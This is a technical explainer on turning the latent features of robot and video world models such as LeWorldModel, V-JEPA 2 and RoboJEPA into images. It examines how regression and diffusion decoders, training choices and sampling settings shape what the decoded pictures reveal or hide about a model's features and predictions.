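# Decoding the Features of Video and Robot World Models into Pixels, and What the Pictures Prove

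## Latent world models and why their features are turned into pictures

A world model is a learned model that predicts how a scene will change, often given a robot's actions. Roboticists build world models so that a robot can test a movement computationally before making it. Many recent world models predict latent features rather than images. These features are numbers that represent a camera frame, and people cannot interpret them by eye. To inspect a prediction, researchers train a separate network, called a decoder, to turn the features into an image or a video clip.

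Decoded pictures can be persuasive but misleading, because a decoder learns from its own training data what images usually look like. It can draw a sharp, plausible block even if the features don't determine where the block is. To conclude anything about the world model, we have to work out which parts of the picture came from the features.

### Encoder, predictor and rollout

Take a robot arm at a table, with a camera pointed at it and a block that the arm has to push onto a marked spot. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, built a small world model and tested it on, among other tasks, a simulated two-dimensional version of this job called Push-T, in which the block is T-shaped and has to end up at the right place and angle. Their model has two parts. The encoder takes a camera frame oₜ and computes its latent features zₜ. The predictor takes those features and an action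 aₜ and computes features for the next frame (the hat marks a predicted value):

zₜ = enc(oₜ)

ẑₜ₊₁ = pred(zₜ, aₜ)

In LeWorldModel, zₜ is a single vector of 192 numbers. Other models keep a grid of vectors, one for each patch of the image. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) uses a 16 × 16 grid with 1,408 numbers at each position, or about 360,000 numbers per frame. The frame itself, at 256 × 256 colour pixels, has only about 197,000. The count of numbers is therefore a poor guide to what the features contain.

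For training, Maes and colleagues run the model on recorded frames and actions and penalise the squared distance between ẑₜ₊₁ and the features that the encoder computes from the real next frame. With this penalty alone, the encoder can map every frame to the same constant, which makes every prediction perfect but useless. LeWorldModel avoids this problem, called collapse, with a second penalty that spreads the features out into a Gaussian distribution. Assran and colleagues avoid it by first training an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, then freezing it so that later training doesn't change it, and fitting a new predictor on about 62 hours of robot recordings.

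A rollout is a chain of predictions. The encoder turns one real frame of the arm and the block into features, and the predictor computes the next features from these and the first action. After that, the predictor takes its own output as input. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) uses "trajectory" only for what happens in the real environment. The distinction is useful because new camera frames don't correct a rollout, so small errors can accumulate.

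To plan, the system first encodes a goal image that shows the block on its spot. The planner draws many random action sequences, rolls each one out, and scores it by the distance between the last predicted features and the goal features. It then draws new sequences around the best ones and repeats the process several times, a procedure called the cross-entropy method. It sends the first action or first few actions of the resulting sequence to the arm, then plans again. None of these steps produces a picture. *LePlanner* (2026), a paper on a controller that works in this kind of latent space, describes the objective as a distance between "vectors no one can look at".

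### Models that draw and models that don't

Some world models avoid the problem by generating frames directly. Genie, DIAMOND and Oasis output images of game-like environments, so people can view their predictions without a separate decoder. But generating images takes time, and planning requires many predictions. Assran and colleagues fine-tuned Cosmos, a video generator, on robot data and compared it with their own feature-predicting model, planning on a single graphics card. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action. Their model took 16 seconds while considering ten times as many candidates, and it did better on most of the object-handling tasks. These 2025 figures cover only one generator, but they show why predicting features instead of pixels is appealing.

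The best-known way to leave them out is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which Yann LeCun proposed in 2022. A JEPA encodes two related inputs, such as an earlier and a later frame, and learns to predict the features of one, not its pixels, from the features of the other. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), a set of lecture notes, explains that the encoders can learn to filter out irrelevant information, so that several different images end up with the same features. Assran and colleagues give the example of a field, where the features can carry the path of a moving object and omit the exact position of each blade of grass. For the robot's table, the features could likewise omit the grain of the wood.

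A JEPA leaves out detail by design, but it also has no way to draw the detail it keeps. *Probing the Latent World* (Liu, 2026) calls this a structural gap because the architecture has no mechanism for turning its features into a form that a person can inspect. An engineer can check whether the block reached its spot, but when it misses, the engineer has only a few hundred or a few hundred thousand numbers to examine.

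### Adding a decoder afterwards

A decoder is a network that takes features and outputs pixels. Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, built a world model on top of a ready-made image encoder and added a decoder "for interpretability". To train the decoder q, they encode a real frame oₜ, pass its features zₜ to q, and adjust q to reduce the pixel error ‖q(zₜ) − oₜ‖². The encoder stays frozen during this training, and the predictor isn't used.

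Zhou and colleagues give practical reasons for training the decoder separately: planning doesn't require generating images, and the decoder cannot interfere with it. When they also used the decoder's error to train the predictor, performance got worse. Separate training also helps anyone using the pictures to study the model. Training an encoder together with a decoder pushes it to keep any detail that helps reconstruct the frame, such as wood grain, so the pictures would come from a different model than the one being studied. If the model is frozen, the decoder may still produce poor images or add detail that the features don't contain, but it cannot change the features themselves.

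After training, the same decoder can process features that the predictor computed, and Assran and colleagues use it this way without further adjustment. The decoder therefore produces two kinds of picture that look alike on the page. A re-encoded frame is a real frame that has passed through the encoder and then the decoder. A decoded prediction is made from predicted features and may not correspond to any real frame.

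Zhou's decoder gives one fixed image for each set of features. Many newer decoders are diffusion models, which work by removing noise. To train one, researchers add random amounts of noise to real images and train a network to estimate the noise in each noisy image. After millions of examples, the network can start from pure noise and remove a little at a time until an image is left. To make it a decoder, they also give it the features of the original image at every step (this is called conditioning). The features help it estimate the noise, so it learns to rely on them. Different starting noise can lead to different images, but if the features fix the position of the block, the block should land in the same place every time. The network will draw some wood grain even if the features contain nothing about it, because the tables in its training data had grain. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez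 and colleagues, 2026) uses a decoder of this kind purely to visualise the predictions of a large robot model.

Liu objects to the whole approach, arguing that when an attached generative network produces a good result, it is impossible to tell how much the encoder contributed and how much the attached network did. A single picture does leave that question open, but "impossible" is too strong, because one can hold the decoder fixed, change the features, and see how the picture changes.

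### Three questions for one picture

Suppose a decoded prediction shows the block resting half on its marked spot and turned slightly to the left, with the caption "the model understands where the block will go". The caption combines three claims, any of which can be false while another is true: the encoder's features contain the block's position, the predictor computed the right future position, and the planner uses the position when it chooses an action.

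Researchers can study what the features contain by using re-encoded real frames or by training probes, which are small models that read one quantity from frozen features. On Push-T, Maes and colleagues trained a linear probe whose estimates of the block's location correlated with the true values at 0.986. For the block's angle, the correlation was 0.902 with a linear probe and 0.990 with a small non-linear network, so the features contain the angle in a form that a linear probe only partly recovers. For a different task, in which an arm handles a cube, they decode a rollout and suggest from it that the latent representation does not fully preserve the angle of the arm's tip. A decoded rollout can't establish this, because the encoder may have dropped the angle, the predictor may have lost it, or the decoder may draw it poorly.

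Checking a prediction requires comparing it with what actually happens. Researchers have the robot carry out the actions, encode the frames that follow, and measure how far the predicted features are from the real ones, a distance known as latent drift. Pictures can also help if they include the right comparisons. Assran and colleagues show the real frames in the top row, the same frames after encoding and decoding in the middle row, and the decoded predictions in the bottom row. In the last predicted frame, a cup sits slightly too low, which they attribute to errors accumulating over the rollout. That explanation is reasonable because the middle row was made with the same decoder but without the predictor.

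A small prediction error is weak evidence of a good model. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing LeWorldModel's penalty against collapse cut its prediction error by four orders of magnitude but lowered its success rate on every task. The features had become easy to predict because they held so little information.

A model uses a detail in planning if that detail affects its choice between actions. The planner compares distances to the goal, and a detail that is present in the features and visible in the picture may hardly affect which action sequence comes out closest. *Rethinking Planning Recovery in Quantized Latent World Models* (2026) distinguishes two sources of error in this comparison. Encoder errors distort the start and goal features, while predictor errors build up over the rollout and can change which action sequence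 looks best.

From each of 64 Push-T starting positions, Min and colleagues ran 300 action sequences in the simulator and recorded how far the block ended up from the goal. They then ranked the sequences by distance from the goal in LeWorldModel's feature space, first using the predicted features and then using the encoded features of the frame that actually resulted. The rank correlation with the block's physical distance from the goal was 0.193 for the predicted features and 0.631 for the encoded ones. The encoded features therefore contained much of the correct ordering, but prediction lost it. On the cube task both correlations were close to zero, so even perfect prediction would not have helped that planner to choose. The sequences came from LeWorldModel's own planner and probably resembled each other, which makes them hard to rank, but a planner has to choose among such sequences. A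 picture of a single predicted future could not have revealed these results.

### A short history of feature inversion

Drawing pictures from features is older than robot world models. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, did it for image classifiers, without training a decoder at all. Given the features Φ₀ of a photograph, they started from random noise and adjusted an image x, step by step, to minimise

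‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² + λR(x)

The first term measures how far the features of x are from the target. The second, R, penalises images that look unnatural, for example because neighbouring pixels differ wildly. Inverting one code of 1,000 numbers from near the classifier's output produced five visibly different images that were practically equivalent to the classifier. Whenever an encoder discards information, many images fit the same features, so the features alone don't determine which image was encoded.

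Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, replaced the search with a trained network, which cut the time per image from about six seconds to about five milliseconds. They kept the encoder fixed and trained the network to minimise squared pixel error. The output that minimises this error is the average of all the images that could have produced the features, so blur shows which details the features don't determine. The network also invented detail. Some of the features came from greyscale images and held no colour, yet the network produced green grass and blue sky, and its colours were often right but occasionally wrong.

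The two methods gave conflicting impressions of essentially the same classifier. In the higher layers, the optimised images were sharper but lost the colours and positions of objects, while the trained network's images were blurry but kept both. Some of that colour information must have been in the features, but some may have come from what the trained network had learned about how things such as lawns look. The pictures alone do not show how much came from each source.

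In 2016, Dosovitskiy and Brox moved on to a generative adversarial network, which still gave one image for each set of features. *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About* (Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent, 2021) conditioned a diffusion model on the features to generate many images for each set. World-model researchers have since adopted both the trained network and the diffusion model, but they face a difficulty that the classifier work did not. Someone who inverts a classifier's features can compare the result with the original photograph. A world model's predicted features don't come from a camera frame, so there is no real image to compare with the decoded prediction unless the robot carries out the actions.

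## Choosing and training a decoder

Researchers building a decoder choose which features to feed it, which frames to train it on, which error to minimise, and whether it produces single frames or whole clips. Each choice changes what a reader can infer from the pictures. The choice of error matters most, because it determines how the decoder fills in details that the features don't specify.

### Which features to decode

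Researchers can train a decoder on any layer of an encoder. To study a world model, it makes sense to decode the features that the predictor outputs and the planner compares with the goal. A decoder trained on an earlier layer would probably give sharper pictures, since that layer is closer to the pixels, but it couldn't show predictions because the predictor doesn't compute that layer.

Zhou and colleagues compared a grid of patch vectors with a single vector for the whole image, using DINOv2, a ready-made encoder that outputs both. Their planner solved 90% of Push-T tasks with the grid and 44% with the single vector. They also decoded the predicted frames and compared them with the real ones using LPIPS, a score based on how differently a trained vision network responds to two images (lower means more alike). The grid scored 0.007 and the single vector 0.039. Zhou and colleagues suggest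 that the single vector loses spatial detail the robot needs. The LPIPS scores alone couldn't establish this, because a weaker predictor or a decoder that rebuilds layouts poorly from one vector would also raise them.

A single vector can hold positions if training leads the encoder to include them. LeWorldModel's vector is half as long as DINOv2's, yet Maes and colleagues report that LeWorldModel has a higher success rate on Push-T than DINO-WM, even when DINO-WM uses its grid. They train their encoder on recordings of the task, while DINOv2 learned from a large collection of general images.

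The design of the decoder also depends on the shape of the features. Zhou and colleagues (2024) had a grid of vectors, each already in roughly the right place in the image, and decoded it with a stack of transposed convolutions. These layers enlarge the grid step by step, spreading each vector over several finer positions, until it reaches the resolution of the image. A single feature vector has no spatial layout, so the decoder has to supply one. *H-JEPA* (2026), which describes a world model with several levels of features, follows LeWorldModel's approach. Its decoder has 256 learned codes, one for each patch in a 16 × 16 layout. Four attention layers combine each code with the feature vector, and a final layer turns the result into the pixels of that patch. All patches receive the same feature vector, so only the learned codes make them differ.

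### Feature counts and pixel counts

Comparing the number of feature values with the number of pixel values gives a rough idea of how much information the features could hold. The table compares them for four models, including RCDM, the diffusion decoder that Bordes and colleagues built for image encoders in 2021.

| Model | Described by | Feature values per frame | Pixel values per frame | Ratio |
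|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA (one camera) | Zholus and colleagues | 15 × 20 × 1,664 = 499,200 | 240 × 320 × 3 = 230,400 | 2.2 to 1 |
| DINO-WM | Zhou and colleagues | 14 × 14 × 384 = 75,264 | 196 × 196 × 3 = 115,248 | 1 to 1.5 |
| RCDM | Bordes and colleagues | 2,048 | 256 × 256 × 3 = 196,608 | 1 to 96 |
| LeWorldModel | Maes and colleagues | 192 | 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 | 1 to 784 |

The ratio suggests only a loose upper limit on the share of the image that survives encoding. If each of LeWorldModel's numbers takes 32 bits, the vector has 6,144 bits, while an image with 8 bits per pixel value has about 1.2 million. The vector therefore can't encode every possible image uniquely, but nearly all possible images are random static, which a robot's camera won't record. Five numbers determine a Push-T frame: two coordinates for the pusher, two for the block, and the block's angle. A vector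 of 192 numbers has plenty of room for these, so in principle a decoder could redraw the frame exactly. For a real kitchen with clutter and changing light, 192 numbers would leave out a lot.

Conversely, half a million numbers may carry very little information about a frame. A collapsed encoder could output the same 499,200 numbers for every frame. Even without collapse, neighbouring vectors can repeat each other, and training may have taught the encoder to discard details it had room to keep. RoboJEPA's encoder may therefore have dropped details even though its ratio shows that lack of space needn't have forced it to.

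How much of an image survives in its features also depends on how they were computed. *VFMF* (Boduljak, Lan and colleagues, 2025) compressed the features of an image encoder in two ways and trained a network to recover the original images. The recovered images were blurry after compression with principal component analysis, a standard linear method, and much better after compression with a learned network. Measuring what features retain requires trying to recover it, so the result depends partly on the decoder.

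### Which frames to train on

None of the recipes described here trains the decoder on predicted features instead of encoded real frames, because a decoder trained that way can hide the predictor's errors. Suppose a predictor always places the block two centimetres too far left. A decoder trained to turn its predictions into the real next frames would learn to draw the block two centimetres further right, and the pictures would look correct.

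*FactorJEPA* (2026), which forecasts crowded street scenes, sets out a protocol for comparing several world models. It trains one decoder for each encoder size, using only encoded frames from the training set, then freezes it and applies it to every model's predictions. This prevents a model from getting better pictures just because its decoder is larger or trained for longer. Zholus and colleagues likewise use a single decoder for all sizes of RoboJEPA. A shared decoder can still handle one model's predictions better than another's if the predictions differ from the features it was trained on.

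A decoder also tends to draw what was common in its training frames. Assran and colleagues train theirs on DROID, a public collection of robot-arm recordings, for 150,000 steps of 1,024 frames each. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), which plans at two time scales with the same encoder, also trains its decoder on DROID, though it trains its world models on both DROID and a second collection, RoboSet. Both groups show decoded pictures of robots in their own labs. A decoder trained only on DROID may draw an unfamiliar object in a new lab as something more common in DROID, even if the features describe the object well.

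*Valdi* (Lindenberg and Chitta, 2026) trains its decoders on frames that match the model more closely. Its models drive a simulated car on a race track and represent each moment with 64 numbers. After training each model, the researchers let it drive and trained a separate decoder on the recordings. They argue that each decoder then learns the features its own model produces, so its pictures reflect that model's predictions. Each model needed its own decoder because the researchers had trained each encoder from scratch, so the same 64 numbers can mean different things in different models.

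This approach makes models harder to compare. A model that drives well gives its decoder more views of the road and fewer of the grass than one that drives badly, so differences between their decoded predictions may be partly due to the decoders.

Lindenberg and Chitta mostly use the pictures to compare different settings of the same model, which avoids this problem. Valdi predicts features by diffusion, so it can produce many futures from one frame and one series of actions. Lindenberg and Chitta generated 100 futures at a time, decoded the final moment of each, and measured how much the pictures differed. Adding denoising steps to the predictor made the pictures much more varied and the driving slightly worse. The decoder was the same at every setting, so the extra variety must have come from the features.

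Training time matters too. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (2026) shows one held-out frame decoded at several points during the decoder's training. The reconstructions become more accurate, although the features never change. If a detail is missing from an early picture, the decoder may not have learned to draw it yet, so it is sensible to keep training until the error on held-out frames stops falling.

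Success on Push-T fell from 92% to 80% when Zhou and colleagues also trained the predictor on the decoder's error. If they used 50 pairs of start and goal, as in their main tests, those rates correspond to 46 and 40 successes. A gap of that size on one task could be chance, so the result is weak evidence that this training hurts planning in general.

### What each loss makes the decoder draw

The encoders discussed here are deterministic, so the same frame always gives the same features. Different frames can share the same features, however. Let p(x) be the frequency of image x in the decoder's training data. Among the images with features z, the probability of each one is

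p(x | z) = p(x) / p(z) if enc(x) = z, and 0 otherwise

where p(z) is the total frequency of all images with those features. In other words, p(x | z) is the training distribution restricted to the images that share z. The features determine which images are possible, and the training data determines how likely each of these is. This is how the decoder's prior, meaning what it has learned about typical images, enters the picture. In practice, two recorded frames almost never have exactly the same features, and the network ends up pooling frames whose features are similar.

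A regression decoder g outputs one image for each z, and its training usually minimises the squared error. For a given z, the expected error splits into two parts:

E[‖g(z) − x‖² | z] = ‖g(z) − m(z)‖² + Var(x | z)

Here m(z) is the mean of all images that share z, and Var(x | z) is their spread around that mean. The decoder can only reduce the first term, which reaches zero when g(z) = m(z). An ideal regression decoder therefore outputs the average image, which is why Dosovitskiy and Brox's reconstructions are blurry.

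Take a single pixel that is black (0) in half of the images sharing z and white (1) in the other half. If the decoder draws the value v, its expected squared error is

½v² + ½(1 − v)² = (v − ½)² + ¼

The best choice is v = 0.5, which gives an error of 0.25. So the decoder draws grey, even though the pixel isn't grey in any of the images.

A diffusion decoder also minimises a squared error, but in its estimate of the noise ε in a noisy image y:

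y = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε

where x is the real image and a runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the clean image). Given y, a and z, the network minimises ‖ε̂(y, a, z) − ε‖². The best estimate is again an average, but only over what is compatible with both the features and the noisy image.

For the black-or-white pixel, sampling starts from pure noise, which carries no information about the pixel, so the network's implied estimate of the clean value is 0.5, the same grey as before. Once some of the noise is gone, one colour becomes more likely than the other. At a = 0.9, for example, a noisy value of 0.7 is much more likely to come from a white pixel than from a black one, and the best estimate is about 0.89. The remaining steps move the value to 1. Different starting noise can lead to 0 instead, and each outcome occurs half of the time. An ideal diffusion decoder therefore draws a single image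 from p(x | z), and that image is as sharp as a real one.

That sharpness increases the pixel error. The drawn pixel has an error of 0 half of the time and 1 the other half, so the expected error is 0.5, twice the regression decoder's. The factor of two holds in general, because a perfect sampler has an expected squared error of 2 Var(x | z). Selecting a decoder by pixel error therefore favours blur, while selecting by appearance favours sampling, even though both decoders had the same features. The two draw the same value, with no error, only where the features determine a pixel completely.

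The difference matters most for objects. Suppose the features show that a block is on the table but leave three equally likely, well-separated places for it. The regression decoder draws three faint blocks, each at a third of full strength, so a viewer can see that the features don't determine the position. The diffusion decoder draws one solid block in one of the three places, and the picture looks exactly like one made from features that do determine the position.

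The choice also affects which network designs will work. The value that minimizes squared error can be computed separately for each pixel, so *H-JEPA* can use a decoder that draws each patch independently. A diffusion decoder has to draw the left and right halves of the block in matching positions, so its network must process the patches together while it removes the noise.

Some regression decoders minimise the absolute error |g(z) − x| instead, which changes what their pictures mean. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* uses absolute error for its DROID decoder and squared error for its Push-T decoder. The median of each pixel's possible values minimises absolute error. In the example with three possible places, each place shows bare table in two thirds of the images, so the median is bare table everywhere and the block disappears. If the block has two possible places, with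 probabilities of 60% and 40%, the decoder draws a solid block in the likelier one. Both pictures lack the blur that would show the reader that the features don't determine the block's position.

Boduljak and colleagues train their image decoder with a combination of absolute error and LPIPS. LPIPS penalises blur because a vision network responds differently to smeared and sharp textures. Adding it usually makes the pictures look better, but moves them further from the average of the images consistent with the features. Blur in that average would have shown which details the features don't determine, so plain squared error is more informative for a regression decoder meant to study a model.

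### How far blur can be trusted

Even with squared error, a decoder can draw sharp details that don't come from the features. Push-T frames contain a green T-shaped outline that never moves. Every image sharing z has it in the same place, so their average does too, and a decoder can draw it perfectly from features that contain nothing about it. Details that rarely vary cause a similar problem. If 95% of the blocks in the training data are red and the features omit colour, the average block is a slightly dull red. The decoder will then draw a blue block as red, with no obvious sign that the features omit its colour.

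Blur has several possible causes, including features that lack the detail and a decoder too small to draw it. Assran and colleagues attribute the blurry backgrounds in their pictures partly to their decoder's low capacity, even though it is a large vision transformer. One way to check is to train a bigger decoder on the same features. If the background becomes sharper on held-out frames, the smaller decoder was at least part of the problem. If nothing changes, it becomes more likely that the features lack the detail, though another decoder design might still do better.

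The predictor can also cause blur in a decoded prediction. Boduljak and colleagues note that a predictor trained with squared error approximates the average of the possible future features, just as a regression decoder approximates the average image. If the block could slide left or right, the predicted features may be a mixture of the two outcomes.

In the hierarchical planner, for example, the blur probably comes from the predictor. The planner describes a stretch of movement with a short code, and the researchers varied how many numbers this code contained. With fewer numbers, the predicted features were further from the real ones and the decoded pictures were blurrier. The encoder stayed the same, so detail lost in encoding can't explain the change. The researchers report that the blurrier predictions often still showed coarse events, such as contact with an object, and that this was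 enough for planning.

### Single frames or whole clips

A decoder can draw each frame from that frame's features alone, or draw a clip from the features of several frames together. Assran and colleagues chose a decoder that draws single frames without random sampling, which they say makes it a better tool for analysing rollouts. Their frozen encoder processes clips of four frames, but the decoder draws each frame separately.

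They give only this brief reason, but an example shows why it makes sense. Suppose that in a five-frame rollout, the predicted features lose the block in the third frame and recover it in the fourth. A single-frame decoder samples from p(xₜ | zₜ), so its third picture shows an empty table and the error is easy to see. A clip decoder samples from p(x₁, …, x₅ | z₁, …, z₅). It has learned from real video that blocks don't vanish for a fraction of a second, and the neighbouring features contain the block's position. It will probably show the block in the third frame too, making the clip look smoother than the prediction was.

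Decoding frames separately also has disadvantages. A diffusion decoder that draws each frame from fresh noise can give the table a different wood grain every time, so the video flickers even if the features are steady. Reusing the same starting noise for all frames reduces the flicker, and a regression decoder doesn't have this source of flicker. Separate frames also can't show movement between them. Zholus and colleagues use a clip decoder that generates three additional frames between each pair of encoded ones, which makes the motion smooth, but the decoder invents part of it.

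Clip decoders also take a lot of compute to train, so starting from an existing video generator is attractive. *FactorJEPA* adapts the decoder of Cosmos by arranging the features in a grid, adding codes for position and time, and updating only some of the decoder's parameters. The adapted decoder keeps much of what Cosmos learned from its original videos, so its prior extends beyond the street scenes used for the adaptation. A realistic-looking detail may therefore come from footage that the researchers never used to train the world model or adapt the decoder.

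Sometimes a full picture is unnecessary. For maze tasks, *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* replaces the image decoder with a small network that computes only the agent's horizontal and vertical position from the features. The researchers then plot the planned path on an image of the maze. The path can still be wrong, but the network cannot add walls, textures or objects, so a reader needs to check only the two coordinates.

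## Encoded appearance and invented motion in a video diffusion decoder

RoboJEPA's decoded videos run at 20 frames a second, but the world model predicts features for only five moments a second, so the decoder has to supply the three frames between each predicted moment and the next. Zholus and colleagues describe the decoder as reconstructing the appearance that the features encode and "imagining" the motion between encoded frames. Both appear in the same smooth video, so telling them apart requires following how the decoder makes a clip.

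### Matching features to video tokens

The decoder generates tokens, which the Cosmos tokenizer then turns into pixels. The tokenizer is a pair of networks, one that compresses video into tokens and one that expands tokens back into video. Each token is a list of 16 numbers describing a small block of space and time. Training the decoder on tokens takes much less compute than training it on pixels, because a clip contains about 44 times fewer token values than pixel values.

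The tokenizer reduces height and width by a factor of eight and time by a factor of four. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) explains that the tokenizer processes the first frame of a clip alone and the rest in groups of four. Zholus and colleagues use clips of 33 frames, numbered 0 to 32, so the tokenizer produces nine grids of tokens. They also pass every fourth frame of the same clip through RoboJEPA's frozen encoder, V-JEPA 2.1, which produces nine grids of features, one for each grid of tokens.

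| Token grid | Video frames it covers | Frame with features | Frames without features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 0 | none |
| 2nd | 1–4 | 4 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 3rd | 5–8 | 8 | 5, 6, 7 |
| 4th to 8th | 9–28 | 12, 16, 20, 24, 28 | the other 15 |
| 9th | 29–32 | 32 | 29, 30, 31 |
| Total | 33 | 9 | 24 |

The decoder must therefore generate 24 of the 33 frames in this 1.6-second clip, or 73%, without features for those frames. The share approaches 75% in longer videos. A 20-second rollout has 401 frames, and 300 of them have no features.

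Zholus and colleagues write that the tokens contain more information than the features. This is true for the frames between those the encoder received, even though the nine token grids contain only 172,800 numbers and the nine feature grids about 4.5 million. The tokenizer processed frame 6, but the encoder never received it. If a block could have taken several paths between frames 4 and 8, its position in frame 6 can't be determined from those two frames, no matter how many numbers are used to describe them.

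Errors in generated frames can affect encoded ones. Frame 8 has its own features, but the tokenizer reconstructs it from the same token grid as frames 5 to 7, so if the decoder invents a wrong movement for those three frames, the error can also affect frame 8.

The tokenizer also adds errors. The version that RoboJEPA uses scores 32.80 decibels on DAVIS, a general video collection, and 35.45 on TokenBench, which includes robot recordings. These scores correspond to typical errors of about six and four brightness levels out of 255. The errors may be larger on RoboJEPA's 240 × 320 frames, which are much smaller than the test videos, because each token covers more of the scene. Part of the tokenizer's training also rewarded realistic-looking output, so it may invent some fine texture. Passing real video through the tokenizer alone would show how much of the error comes from this stage.

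### How the features guide the decoder

Zholus and colleagues train only a transformer with about 800 million parameters, and they freeze the encoder, the predictor and both halves of the tokenizer. To make a clip, the transformer turns nine token grids of pure noise into clean tokens, which the tokenizer then expands into 33 frames.

At the start of each denoising step, the decoder joins each noisy token to the 1,664 feature values from the same place and moment, and a linear layer mixes the two. The feature grid has 15 × 20 positions and the token grid has 30 × 40, so each 2 × 2 block of tokens shares one feature vector. If the features encode a cup at the left edge of the table, the tokens for that edge receive them directly, and the decoder doesn't have to learn how the two grids correspond.

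Each token grid can also draw on others within a four-grid window, which covers 0.8 seconds. This helps keep the video steady but, as in any clip decoder, lets features from one moment affect the picture at another.

For training, Zholus and colleagues add noise ε to the clean tokens x with the same formula as before, in which a runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (no noise). Instead of estimating the noise, this decoder estimates the clean tokens from the noisy input y and minimises ‖x̂(y, a, z) − x‖². The errors in the two kinds of estimate are related by

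‖x̂ − x‖² = ((1 − a) / a) · ‖ε̂ − ε‖²

The factor is 9 at a = 0.1, where most of the signal is gone, and 1/9 at a = 0.9. This loss therefore puts much more weight than plain noise estimation on very noisy inputs, where the features provide most of the usable information. That suits a decoder meant to display features, and it may also improve the result of the first denoising step.

Zholus and colleagues make the noisiest training input pure noise. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Common Diffusion Noise Schedules and Sample Steps are Flawed*, found that many diffusion models leave some signal from the real image in that input, even though they start from pure noise when generating. In Stable Diffusion, an image generator, this mismatch largely limited the output to images of medium brightness. A feature decoder trained this way could also learn to read the scene's brightness from the noisy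 input instead of from the features. RoboJEPA's decoder has only the features and its prior to work with at the first step.

In 10% of training examples, chosen at random, Zholus and colleagues replace the features with zeros. The network thereby also learns to generate robot video without features, which makes a technique called classifier-free guidance possible. At each step, the network makes one estimate with the features and one without, and combines them:

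x̂_guided = x̂(no features) + w · (x̂(features) − x̂(no features))

Suppose the estimate for some value is 0.5 without features and 0.6 with them. A guidance weight of 3 gives 0.8, so a slight tendency in the features becomes a strong one in the picture. Many image generators use weights well above 1 because the results look better. Zholus and colleagues use 1.0, which leaves the estimate at 0.6, and call this the most faithful setting for visualisation. It is the right choice for studying a world model. Anyone judging a decoded video from another model needs to know its guidance weight, because a high weight can make weakly encoded details look certain.

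### What can happen in 200 milliseconds

At five features a second, encoded frames are 200 milliseconds apart. A block that bounces off the table at just under one metre per second rises about 5 centimetres and lands again in that time. If it lands where it started, both encoded frames show it lying on the table. The decoder will probably draw it lying still in the three frames between them, since resting blocks usually stay at rest in robot recordings. The video will then look smooth but omit the bounce.

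A slip raises a similar problem. Suppose a cup drops 2 centimetres through the gripper's fingers in 70 milliseconds before they tighten. The next features can show that the cup is lower, but the decoder may spread the drop evenly over the whole interval between features. An engineer watching the video would see a slow slide and might look for a weak grip instead of a sudden loss of contact.

A tap can be even harder to reconstruct. For most of its training data, RoboJEPA represents an action as the difference between the robot's pose at one encoded frame and at the next. If the gripper taps the cup and returns to its starting point between those frames, the difference is zero. Some versions of the DROID data instead give the predictor all eight commands issued during a step. It could then predict that the tap knocks the cup over, but the decoder receives only the resulting features. The decoder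 might show the cup toppling by itself or add a contact at the wrong moment.

Smooth movements are easier to fill in. If an object accelerates steadily at α and we draw it moving in a straight line at constant speed between two encoded frames T seconds apart, the largest position error is

αT² / 8

Over 200 milliseconds, the error is 5 millimetres for an arm accelerating at 1 metre per second squared and about 5 centimetres for an object in free fall. The decoder can do better than a straight line because features from neighbouring moments show whether an object is speeding up. These features help less with contacts, which change an object's motion abruptly.

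A lower feature rate leaves the decoder more motion to invent, because the gaps between features are longer. In the formula above, halving the rate makes the error four times as large. Zholus and colleagues argue the opposite, that the decoder has little motion to invent because the world model's feature rate is low. There may still be little to invent, but if so it is because the recorded robots mostly move slowly and smoothly.

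They also write that the 20-frame-a-second video "covers exactly the same motion" as the features. The video covers the same stretch of time, and a good decoder will match the features at the encoded frames. But many different movements can connect the same two frames, and the features don't determine which one occurred.

The division into encoded appearance and invented motion also leaves out invented appearance, such as wood grain that the features omit. The decoder adds it to every frame, including the encoded ones, so even a frame with its own features isn't entirely trustworthy. Conversely, much of what appears in the generated frames is well supported. For example, a shelf in the same place at frames 4 and 8 was almost certainly there at frame 6.

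### Why two denoising steps may not prove certainty

Zholus and colleagues train the decoder on 1,000 noise levels but generate each clip in two steps, or four when generating a video continuously, one new token grid at a time. They attribute the small number of steps to the features already determining most of the appearance, so that the distribution of possible outputs has nearly a single peak. If they are right, needing so few steps is a sign that the features contain most of the picture.

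The explanation is plausible. If only one clip matched the features, an ideal decoder would produce it at the first step, and the second step would change nothing. But two steps can also produce a presentable video when many clips match the features.

As with the black-or-white pixel earlier, the best estimate from pure noise is an average, in this case of all token grids that fit the features. *One More Step* (2023) describes the same effect in image generators. When the input contains no signal, the model predicts the mean of the data, whatever the noise. The first step of a diffusion decoder is therefore equivalent to a regression decoder and gives the same result for every seed (the number that determines the starting noise).

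RoboJEPA's sampler, DDIM, then mixes this average with noise at an intermediate level, and the network makes a second and final estimate. Standard DDIM reuses the starting noise here instead of drawing new noise. Different seeds can lead to different videos only at this second step.

Take one token value that is 0 in half of the clips that fit the features and 1 in the other half. The first step gives 0.5. If the second step takes place at a = 0.5, an ideal network's final output is

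1 / (1 + e^(−ε))

where ε is the starting noise for that value. About two thirds of seeds give a result between 0.27 and 0.73, although the true value is always 0 or 1. The variance across seeds is 0.043, while the true variance is 0.25. Someone who generated many two-step videos and measured how much they differed would find only about a sixth of the real uncertainty.

When the possible versions of a clip differ more, the output usually lands close to one of them. Suppose the features allow two positions for a block, and the two versions of the clip differ by 1 in each of 100 token values. The evidence from these values adds up, so the exponent in the formula is typically ten times as large, and about three quarters of seeds end up at least 95% of the way to one version or the other. The same two-step sampler can therefore average away a small uncertain detail but draw a solid block in one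 place, even though the features allow two.

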